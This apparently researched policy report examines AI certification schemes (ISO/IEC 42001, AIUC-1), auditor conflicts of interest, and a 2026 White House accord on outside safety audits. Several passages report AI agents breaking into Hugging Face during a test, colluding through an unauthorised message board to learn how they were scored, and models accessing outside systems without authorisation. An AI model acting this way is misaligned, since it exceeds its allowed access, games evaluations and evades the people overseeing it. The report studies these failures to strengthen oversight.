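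The company then works through a list of 38 controls. Linford & Co's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* lists their subjects, including the data used to build a system, its effects on people, and dealings with suppliers. The company declares which controls apply to it in a document called the statement of applicability. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard does not require any specific AI control.

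An online reference guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), describes what the auditors do next. In the first stage they judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second they test the system, starting from the statement of applicability, and look at the company's internal audits and its assessments of how its AI affects people. A panel that took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

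The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. At each one, the certifier reviews how the company checks its own performance and corrects its mistakes, paying special attention to AI systems added since the full audit. The certifier can also make an extra visit after an AI incident or a change of scope. To renew the certificate, the company has to pass another full audit.

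Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model sometimes lies to its users. If the developer records the risk, puts a manager in charge of it, explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and reviews the decision every six months, it could probably get the certificate and still release the model. An auditor could object that the explanation was inadequate or that the developer had skipped the reviews. But the auditor could not fail the developer over how often the model lies, because the standard sets no limit.

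A certifier can apply for accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, appeared only in 2025. CEPA reports that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. The first in the United States was the audit firm Schellman. Certifiers can also issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check for it.

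### Which frontier developers hold it

CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the holders. Of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, only Meta is missing from the list. The certificates cover different things:

- OpenAI states on its security page that its certificate covers its consumer and business products and its models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*.
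- Anthropic holds one for its AI management system, as reported in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs*.
- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Google Cloud does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.
- Microsoft and Amazon Web Services hold certificates for parts of their AI operations.

These descriptions don't make clear whether "products and models" includes OpenAI's internal tests of unreleased agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. A customer would have to ask for the full scope statement to find out, and would still not normally see the auditors' findings.

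An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps with sales. CEPA calls it AI's first global trust mark and says it gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. It has less legal benefit, because it does not create a presumption that the company complies with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 two European standards bodies published a separate standard for providers of high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission recognises that standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

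### AIUC-1 and its owner's insurance business

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it for AI agents. The standard has more than 50 controls under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. If a developer sought certification for a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, AIUC would try to trick the agent into refunding someone who had bought nothing, or into revealing another customer's address.

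Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, says that AIUC runs the technical tests, which involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and issues the certificate. The auditor collects other evidence and writes the report. This evidence includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that also audits against the standard.

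AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, which suits a product whose maker may change the underlying model several times a year. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent quarterly testing. But the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the yearly audit, as security specialist Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to find out exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

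The accounting firm KPMG holds the certificate for an agent system of its own. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. None of the five is a frontier developer. A certificate for Harvey's legal assistant would not show whether the company that trained the underlying model had handled that model's risks well.

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser cites the argument of another critic, Zack Korman, that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage.

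The reply has some force, but only when AIUC expects to lose more from claims than it earns. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earned $50,000 from certifying and insuring a careless company's agent and expected a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected loss would be $20,000, so it would still profit. At a 10% chance, the expected loss would be $100,000, and it would do better to refuse. If the company bought the certificate without the insurance, AIUC would have no claims to pay. Nor would it pay for harm that the policy excluded, or for damage above the policy's limit.

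In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The two present their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which accountants check a service company's general controls, such as those that protect customers' data. The AICPA sets professional standards for SOC work and can act against members who break them, so the accountants now answer to someone besides AIUC. But AIUC still has a financial interest in the certificates it issues, so its conflict of interest remains.

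### How much a buyer can infer from a certificate

A certificate is useful only if bad developers find it harder to get than good ones. Suppose half of all developers are sound, meaning their safety practice is as good as a buyer would want, and an audit passes 95% of the sound developers and 60% of the unsound ones. Out of 400 developers, 190 of the 200 sound ones get the certificate, and so do 120 of the 200 unsound ones. The chance that a certified developer is sound is therefore 190 ÷ 310, or 61%. The buyer would have assumed 50% without the certificate, so the certificate adds little. If the audit passed only 10% of the unsound developers, the figure would be 190 ÷ 210, or 90%.

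Both results assume that every developer applies, and adverse selection would lower them. If all of the unsound developers applied but only half of the sound ones did, only 44% of those certified by the lax audit would be sound, and a buyer would do better to choose a developer without a certificate. The strict audit's result would fall much less.

| Invented case, 400 developers | Sound and certified | Unsound and certified | Chance that a certified developer is sound |
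|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lax audit, all apply | 190 | 120 | 61% |
| Strict audit, all apply | 190 | 20 | 90% |
| Lax audit, half of the sound ones apply | 95 | 120 | 44% |
| Strict audit, half of the sound ones apply | 95 | 20 | 83% |

A lax audit can still reject many applicants. In the first case, the lax audit turns away 90 of 400 applicants, or 22.5%, almost twice the 12% that TRUSTe, the website privacy certifier, cited in its own defence.

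To do this calculation for a real scheme, a buyer would need to know how many unsound applicants pass. Certifiers can't easily supply that number, because they would have to know which applicants they had misjudged. Researchers in other fields have estimated it by comparing certifiers' verdicts with measurements made by others.

### The TRUSTe seal

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy about twice as often as other sites. The comparison can also be made in the other direction, as in the example above. Of the untrustworthy sites in the sample, 0.38% had the seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. One holder in January 2006 was Direct Revenue, which made advertising software known for installing itself without consent and disguising itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

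Edelman blamed weak checking, as TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. He also found that TRUSTe's membership had deteriorated. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites certified in January 2006. This fits a pattern in which reputable early members build a seal's reputation and worse companies later take advantage of it. The evidence is indirect, though, because he had to assume that sites rated bad at the time of his study had always been bad.

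Payment by the applicant cannot be the whole explanation. BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal program, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999. But it examined applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, or about 1%, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

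BBBOnLine may have lost business because it was strict. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe was still in business years later.

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe had told the public that it re-checked every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and did not admit the allegations. Visitors who relied on the seal had no way of knowing about the missed checks, though these do not prove that any particular site had broken the rules.

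### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the factory's air and water emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator re-approved audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the readings.

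Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors by accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

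The colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors, to check how honest those audits were. In 29% of cases the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems, they found that the firms reported more truthfully when their pay and next job did not depend on the factory. The improvement therefore did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

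Factories in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey measured actual emissions about six months after the last audits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest improvement. The dirtiest factories had cut the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator could shut a factory or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

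The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Bribes could undermine a higher fee if nobody re-checked the work. Re-checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings. Evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped further in the second year.

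### What the AI schemes have in common with the reform

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No, the company chooses | No for the auditor, but AIUC always runs the technical tests |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee | No | No |
| A second team repeats some of the work unannounced | No, though accreditation bodies review certifiers | No, though AIUC observes an audit before full approval |
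| Pay depends on accuracy | No | Not for auditors, but AIUC can lose money on agents it insures |
| A regulator can act on a bad result | No | No |

AIUC-1 is somewhat closer to the reform. A seller can look for a lenient auditor, but has to accept AIUC's own tests. A second team could also try to reproduce the test results on the same version of the agent, much as the colleges re-measured the factories' emissions. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be harder to repeat, because two honest auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company manages its risks well.

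AIUC's approval process is a weaker check on auditors than Gujarat's surprise visits. Sensiba won full approval after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service. An auditor is likely to be careful when it knows that the body deciding on its approval is watching, whereas Gujarat's auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat. The quarterly retests don't fix this weakness, because they retest the agent and don't check the auditor's work.

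Even if a voluntary scheme copied every other part of the reform, it could not require companies to be audited. Gujarat's law required factories to have an audit, although about 30% of those in the trial failed to file a report in any given year. An AI company that fails a strict audit can go without the certificate or apply to an easier scheme. Stricter auditing might therefore reduce the number of certified companies without changing how the uncertified ones behave. That could still help buyers, but it would do less for everyone else. Some American states have begun to address part of the problem by approving auditors themselves.

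The reform would also be hard to copy because there are so few frontier AI developers and qualified assessors. An assessor assigned at random might already be advising a competitor, or might lack the expertise to examine that developer's systems. A common fund would be easier to arrange. Developers could pay into it according to their size, as nuclear utilities do for INPO, and a body they did not control could choose and pay the assessors.

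### Certificates issued on weak evidence

The Gujarat audits are the clearest documented case of auditors approving what they had not properly checked. In a well-documented privacy case from the United States, TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 after complaints from users and found nothing wrong. Litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million people, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

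No established case of this kind is known for ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, but both schemes are new, and outsiders seldom see the evidence behind a certificate.

The anonymous publication deepdelver recently alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for SOC 2 and other ordinary security certificates, had drafted assessments that independent auditors should have written. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve said in April 2026 that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had prevented it from commenting earlier. Delve also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, but neither the statement nor the split shows that the allegation is true.

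In its notice *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. The notice reports no findings. The AICPA says it will act against members who failed to follow professional standards or had not enrolled in the profession's peer review. It also helps state authorities deal with unlicensed firms. The AICPA therefore has some means of disciplining auditors, but it began looking into these allegations only after someone outside the system had published a complaint.

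### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers argue that they have more to lose from a careless audit than from an unhappy client, because companies will stop paying for their signature if customers stop believing it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a version of this case. She writes that an opinion is only as credible as the people who give it and the evidence behind it, and that assessors have to demonstrate their independence. Her firm sells this kind of work, so she has an interest in making the case. But she concedes the main dangers. A developer can agree a narrow scope with its assessor, or hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now judging, and customers may then read too much into a favourable report.

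The argument about reputation depends on customers finding out when an audit was bad. Edelman suggested that worthless seals survive because some users learn slowly and others never learn. TRUSTe's seal evidently still had commercial value, since hundreds of companies renewed it every year. Corporate buyers of AI are probably harder to fool than casual visitors to a website, because they can employ specialists, ask for the auditor's report and refuse to sign a contract. They also have some influence over what AIUC tests, since more than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to the consortium that helps shape its standard.

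Those buyers mostly want to protect their own companies. A bank will care whether an agent leaks its customers' data, but it has less reason to care whether the developer of the underlying model could stop a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital. A certifier could therefore keep an excellent reputation among its paying customers without examining whether developers can prevent such attacks.

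Accreditation, the other part of the certifiers' defence, is more than a formality because a certifier can lose it. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality review. The Gujarat case suggests that such rules may not be enough, since auditors there also needed official approval and could lose it. But the regulator had stopped taking their reports seriously and hardly reviewed them, so accreditation may work better where someone checks the reports. A certifier that trusted its auditors could have another firm repeat a random sample of their audits without warning, and publish how often the results differed.

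## The White House accord and the outside assessors inside AI companies

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to have outside auditors check their AI safety controls. The accord contains no penalty and does not define an independent auditor. It does not have the companies inspect one another, although Trump said they would be policing each other. A few outside assessors already see more of a developer's work than its customers do. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much such an assessor can learn and what it can miss.

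### What the six companies signed

The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. The American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, holds a copy. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

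Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members but includes xAI, which has never joined the Forum.

Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of the kind the accord is meant to prevent. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The day before the meeting, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's own safety tests.

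Each company committed itself to four layers of control, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
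3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer usefully covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that customers have never used. The proposed testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would have excluded those models.

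The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer had designed its monitor only to catch agents acting alone, as in the invented case at the start of this report, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended. A good auditor would add that the design was inadequate, but the accord does not require auditors to judge the design.

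The fourth layer could do more. At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings stayed with two executives for more than two and a half years. At an AI company, a committee that heard directly from the safety team would not depend on executives to pass warnings on. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It therefore matters a good deal whether an executive can edit the safety team's report before the committee sees it, and the accord leaves that to each company.

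None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model until it has fixed a fault. The Frontier Model Forum's membership conditions are not very strict, but they do require safety reviews that can delay a release.

### Whether the companies will police each other

Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Feng, 2026, *Trump meets with top tech leaders to discuss regulations*). The same day, he also said that they were going to police themselves. Musk's description was closer to Trump's first statement. He said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*).

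The text fits only the second description. Its opening principle is that every company is responsible for its own technology. Each company has its own controls, checking team and board committee, and engages its own outside auditor. No signatory has a right to test another signatory's models, read its audit report or question its staff. Musk may have been describing the peer review he had been proposing since July.

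The signatories' one joint task is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. An engineer from one company could tell another at such a meeting that its controls were poor. But the Forum's members have been meeting since 2023 without any public sign that they grade one another, and the accord gives the new meetings no power that the Forum lacked. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also warns that joint standard-setting could raise antitrust concerns.

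Zuckerberg gave a more accurate account than Trump or Musk. He described several levels of review, including a company's internal risk reviews, external auditors and the company's board, and did not mention rivals.

### What follows a broken promise

When asked whether anyone could enforce the accord, Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the Department of Justice or the FBI could rein in companies that broke the law. Feng points out that this would require AI laws, which the meeting did not produce.

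Some existing law may still apply. Hacking is already a crime, although prosecutors would have to work out whom to charge when an AI agent did it without instructions. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers, as it did with TRUSTe. It could similarly act against an AI company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor and described the result accurately.

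Trump also said that he would name about ten people to a committee to oversee the effort. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its other leaders. The force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring describe its job as coordinating federal policy, a weaker role than that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant.

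### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the force met the six companies, and the White House published a short timetable that evening, as Stan reports.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
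| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

On the last item, the companies say only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that missed the date would therefore not clearly have broken its word.

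The dates are also in an awkward order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to use. This could work well if the auditor helped expose gaps in the draft standards. But the company could also agree on a fee and scope first, then write standards that the agreed work was sure to cover. An auditor that helped write the standards would later be judging its own advice.

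Auditors have no deadline to finish, and there is no commitment to publish their findings. On 1 January outsiders should be able to see which companies have named an auditor, but they may learn only much later, or never, whether any auditor has found a fault.

Some companies will have little to do to meet the accord. AP reports that the signatories already take some of these measures or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, had signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and could probably count one of them as its auditor.

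### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House had sought voluntary commitments from AI companies before the 2026 accord. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. All six signatories of the 2026 accord except xAI had also made the earlier commitments.

The 2023 commitments covered more subjects than the new accord. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward people who reported vulnerabilities, help the public recognise AI-generated material, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Like the accord,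 these commitments carried no penalty for non-compliance, and the companies presented them as a stopgap until laws were in place.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had done what the guide described. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

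The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something left a lot out.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, partly because a description of its defences would help a thief. The zeros show only that the public could not tell whether 11 companies were protecting their models, two years after they had promised to. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making such commitments should disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

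By that test, the accord is only a modest improvement. It adds an auditor and a board committee, which can see evidence that a company would never publish. But the auditor reports to the committee, and the accord requires neither to tell the public anything. If researchers repeated the scoring exercise in 2028, they could check whether each company had an auditor and a committee, but they would have no better evidence than before of whether the controls worked.

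One of the 2023 promises did have a lasting result. The companies promised to create or join a forum for shared safety standards, and five days later four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum. Companies seem to find it easier to keep a promise to set up a body than a promise to reveal evidence, and most of the December deadlines are for setting up bodies.

### Assessors with more than a customer's access

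In September 2026, the month of the accord, Amodei called for evaluators to have access like that of a company's employees. This is much more demanding than hiring an auditor. Such an evaluator could search the company's records, follow up a remark made in a meeting and find the engineer who knew what had happened.

Assessors can miss problems when the company chooses the evidence they see. Suppose, for example, that a developer's safety staff objected to 200 decisions in a year, and managers overruled ten of the objections without giving a reason. An assessor has time to read 20 of the files. If the company selects them, it can leave out all ten. If the assessor selects 20 at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the ten will turn up. Access helps most when the assessor has enough staff to use it. With three times as many, this assessor could read 60 files, and the chance would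 rise to 97%.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors go some way in this direction. The four have different specialities:

- Apollo Research tests models for scheming.
- METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and studies the risk that they could escape control.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for finding and explaining unexpected behaviour in models.
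- Goodfire, a company, studies the computations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers.

Together, the four organisations could examine a model quite thoroughly, from its outward behaviour to its internal workings. But they specialise in models more than in management, and none of them became known for examining how executives decide to release a product. INPO teams, by contrast, included people who had run reactors and knew what a badly supervised shift looked like.

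Anthropic's closest equivalent is METR's review of the company's sabotage risk reports. In the first report, published in 2025, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their instructions. METR examined the argument and broadly agreed with the conclusion. Such a review is useful because the developer has to set out its reasoning in full, which lets a critic look for the weak step. The drawback is that the reviewer starts from the company's account of its own controls.

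Google has used outside assessors mainly to test models around their launch. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named Apollo Research among the firms that had independently assessed the model, and said it had given early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Naming the testers was an improvement on leaving them anonymous, as some developers had done. But a test before launch cannot show what a model does inside the company during training, or afterwards when thousands of copies are working together.

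An assessor's right to publish matters as much as its access. An assessor that sees everything but needs the developer's permission to publish can warn the developer, but cannot warn anyone else if the developer ignores it. An assessor that has less access but can publish freely may do more for the public. The accord does not address publication rights.

### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR published its findings the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

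METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

A customer could not have discovered any of this, because the agents had no public version to test. Hugging Face could see only what had reached its own systems. An investigator needed records from inside OpenAI to find the message board and count the agents that used it.

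The findings also change what a developer should do next. Securing each agent's workspace better might have been enough if a single agent had broken out, but hundreds were cooperating, so a developer also has to monitor what they send each other. Hiding the answer key more carefully would not stop agents that are mostly trying to find out how they are being graded.

That conclusion about motive is the least certain part of METR's findings, and its count of the agents is more reliable. Investigators can read what an agent wrote while it worked, but an agent's written reasoning is not always a full or accurate account of why it acted. The 700 agents may also have had several motives.

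The investigation, as its title indicates, was about the agents, not OpenAI's management. The New York Times reported more than a month later that executives had dismissed warnings. Even an assessor that reconstructs an incident very well may not learn who could have prevented it unless it can read messages between managers and talk to staff who feel free to answer. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom said he had been told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denies that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Even so, other employees may now be more reluctant to tell an assessor more than it asks for.

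METR also arrived after the break-in. The investigation could help prevent another incident, but the auditors envisaged in the accord are supposed to find weaknesses before the agents do.

### How much assurance the current arrangements give

An audit can range from a few weeks of testing a chatbot to a search of the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

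| Level | What the auditor relies on and can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly judges a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
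| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it has tested every model before using it internally. At AAL-1, the auditor might accept the statement and concentrate on one model's test results. At AAL-2, the auditor would ask for the records and interview the staff who ran the tests, but the company could still leave a model out of what it disclosed. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need to establish that no model had been left out, perhaps by accounting for all the computing power the company had used. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably without exposing the company's secrets.

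Most of the current arrangements are newer than the paper or are not among its examples, so placing them on the scale requires judgement.

| Arrangement | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of 2025 | AAL-1 at most | Each saw only released models, through an interface open to customers |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | It covered the company's controls, but started from the company's own account |
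| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | It went deep into non-public evidence, but on one incident |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | They open up non-public material, but the assessors specialise in models and not in the whole company |
| An audit under the accord | Anywhere from below AAL-1 to AAL-2 | The accord sets no minimum for access or evidence |

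The last row is the most important. Two companies could both keep their promise under the accord, one with an examination lasting months and the other with a short review of documents. Customers would not know which company had which kind of audit unless the companies published its level.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend several measures that the accord lacks. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. Under that rule, an audit of a monitor that watches 50 agents would expire if the company started running 1,000.

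Like the accord, they include misuse and hacking among the risks to audit, but they add the theft of models and users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The idea comes from the board that polices American accountants.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the company behind AIUC-1 helped write the paper. OpenAI has since engaged the first three, along with one other organisation. The paper's contributors would all gain work or influence if audits became normal, but some of its recommendations would make things harder for them, especially the proposal for a body that could strike them off.

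### The critics and the signatories

Critics most often complain that the accord leaves its central terms undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle a conflict of interest. She also asks what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding. If the developer can press the auditor to narrow the audit's scope, the board committee may receive a report that no longer describes the risk, and will then ensure that the company fixes the wrong problem.

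Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from tighter rules on who may do them. But she is right about the missing definitions, as the text shows. Her remedy deserves more caution. She says that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither skill qualifies a person to assess everything. If the signatories adopted rules written with accounting firms in mind, they might exclude the small research groups that are best at finding dangerous behaviour.

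There are few of those groups, however. METR has worked on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo Research on models from both OpenAI and Google. Six companies have to find auditors by the end of the year, and they will draw partly on the same few dozen specialists. Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent challenges. Because the deadline is four weeks away, some companies will probably hire large audit firms with plenty of staff but little experience of frontier models.

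METR has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Avoiding payment protects its independence but leaves it reliant on donors, and a charity may find it hard to grow as fast as the companies it examines. A firm that charges developers can hire more people, but it faces pressure to please its clients.

Other critics doubt the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. But Shri Narayanan, an engineer at Jia's university,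 thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that companies also innovate in safety.

The signatories mostly defend the accord as a first step. Amodei called it "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. This defense fairly answers the complaint about missing definitions, since a one-page document could hardly settle them, but it does not address the complaint that the companies will write the definitions themselves. The six signatories include the firms the standards will bind, and smaller developers have no place in their meetings. Incumbents could set standards too low for safety, or make compliance so expensive that only they could afford it. Desai raises the second danger, but a standard that required a lot of paperwork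 and little evidence could have both problems.

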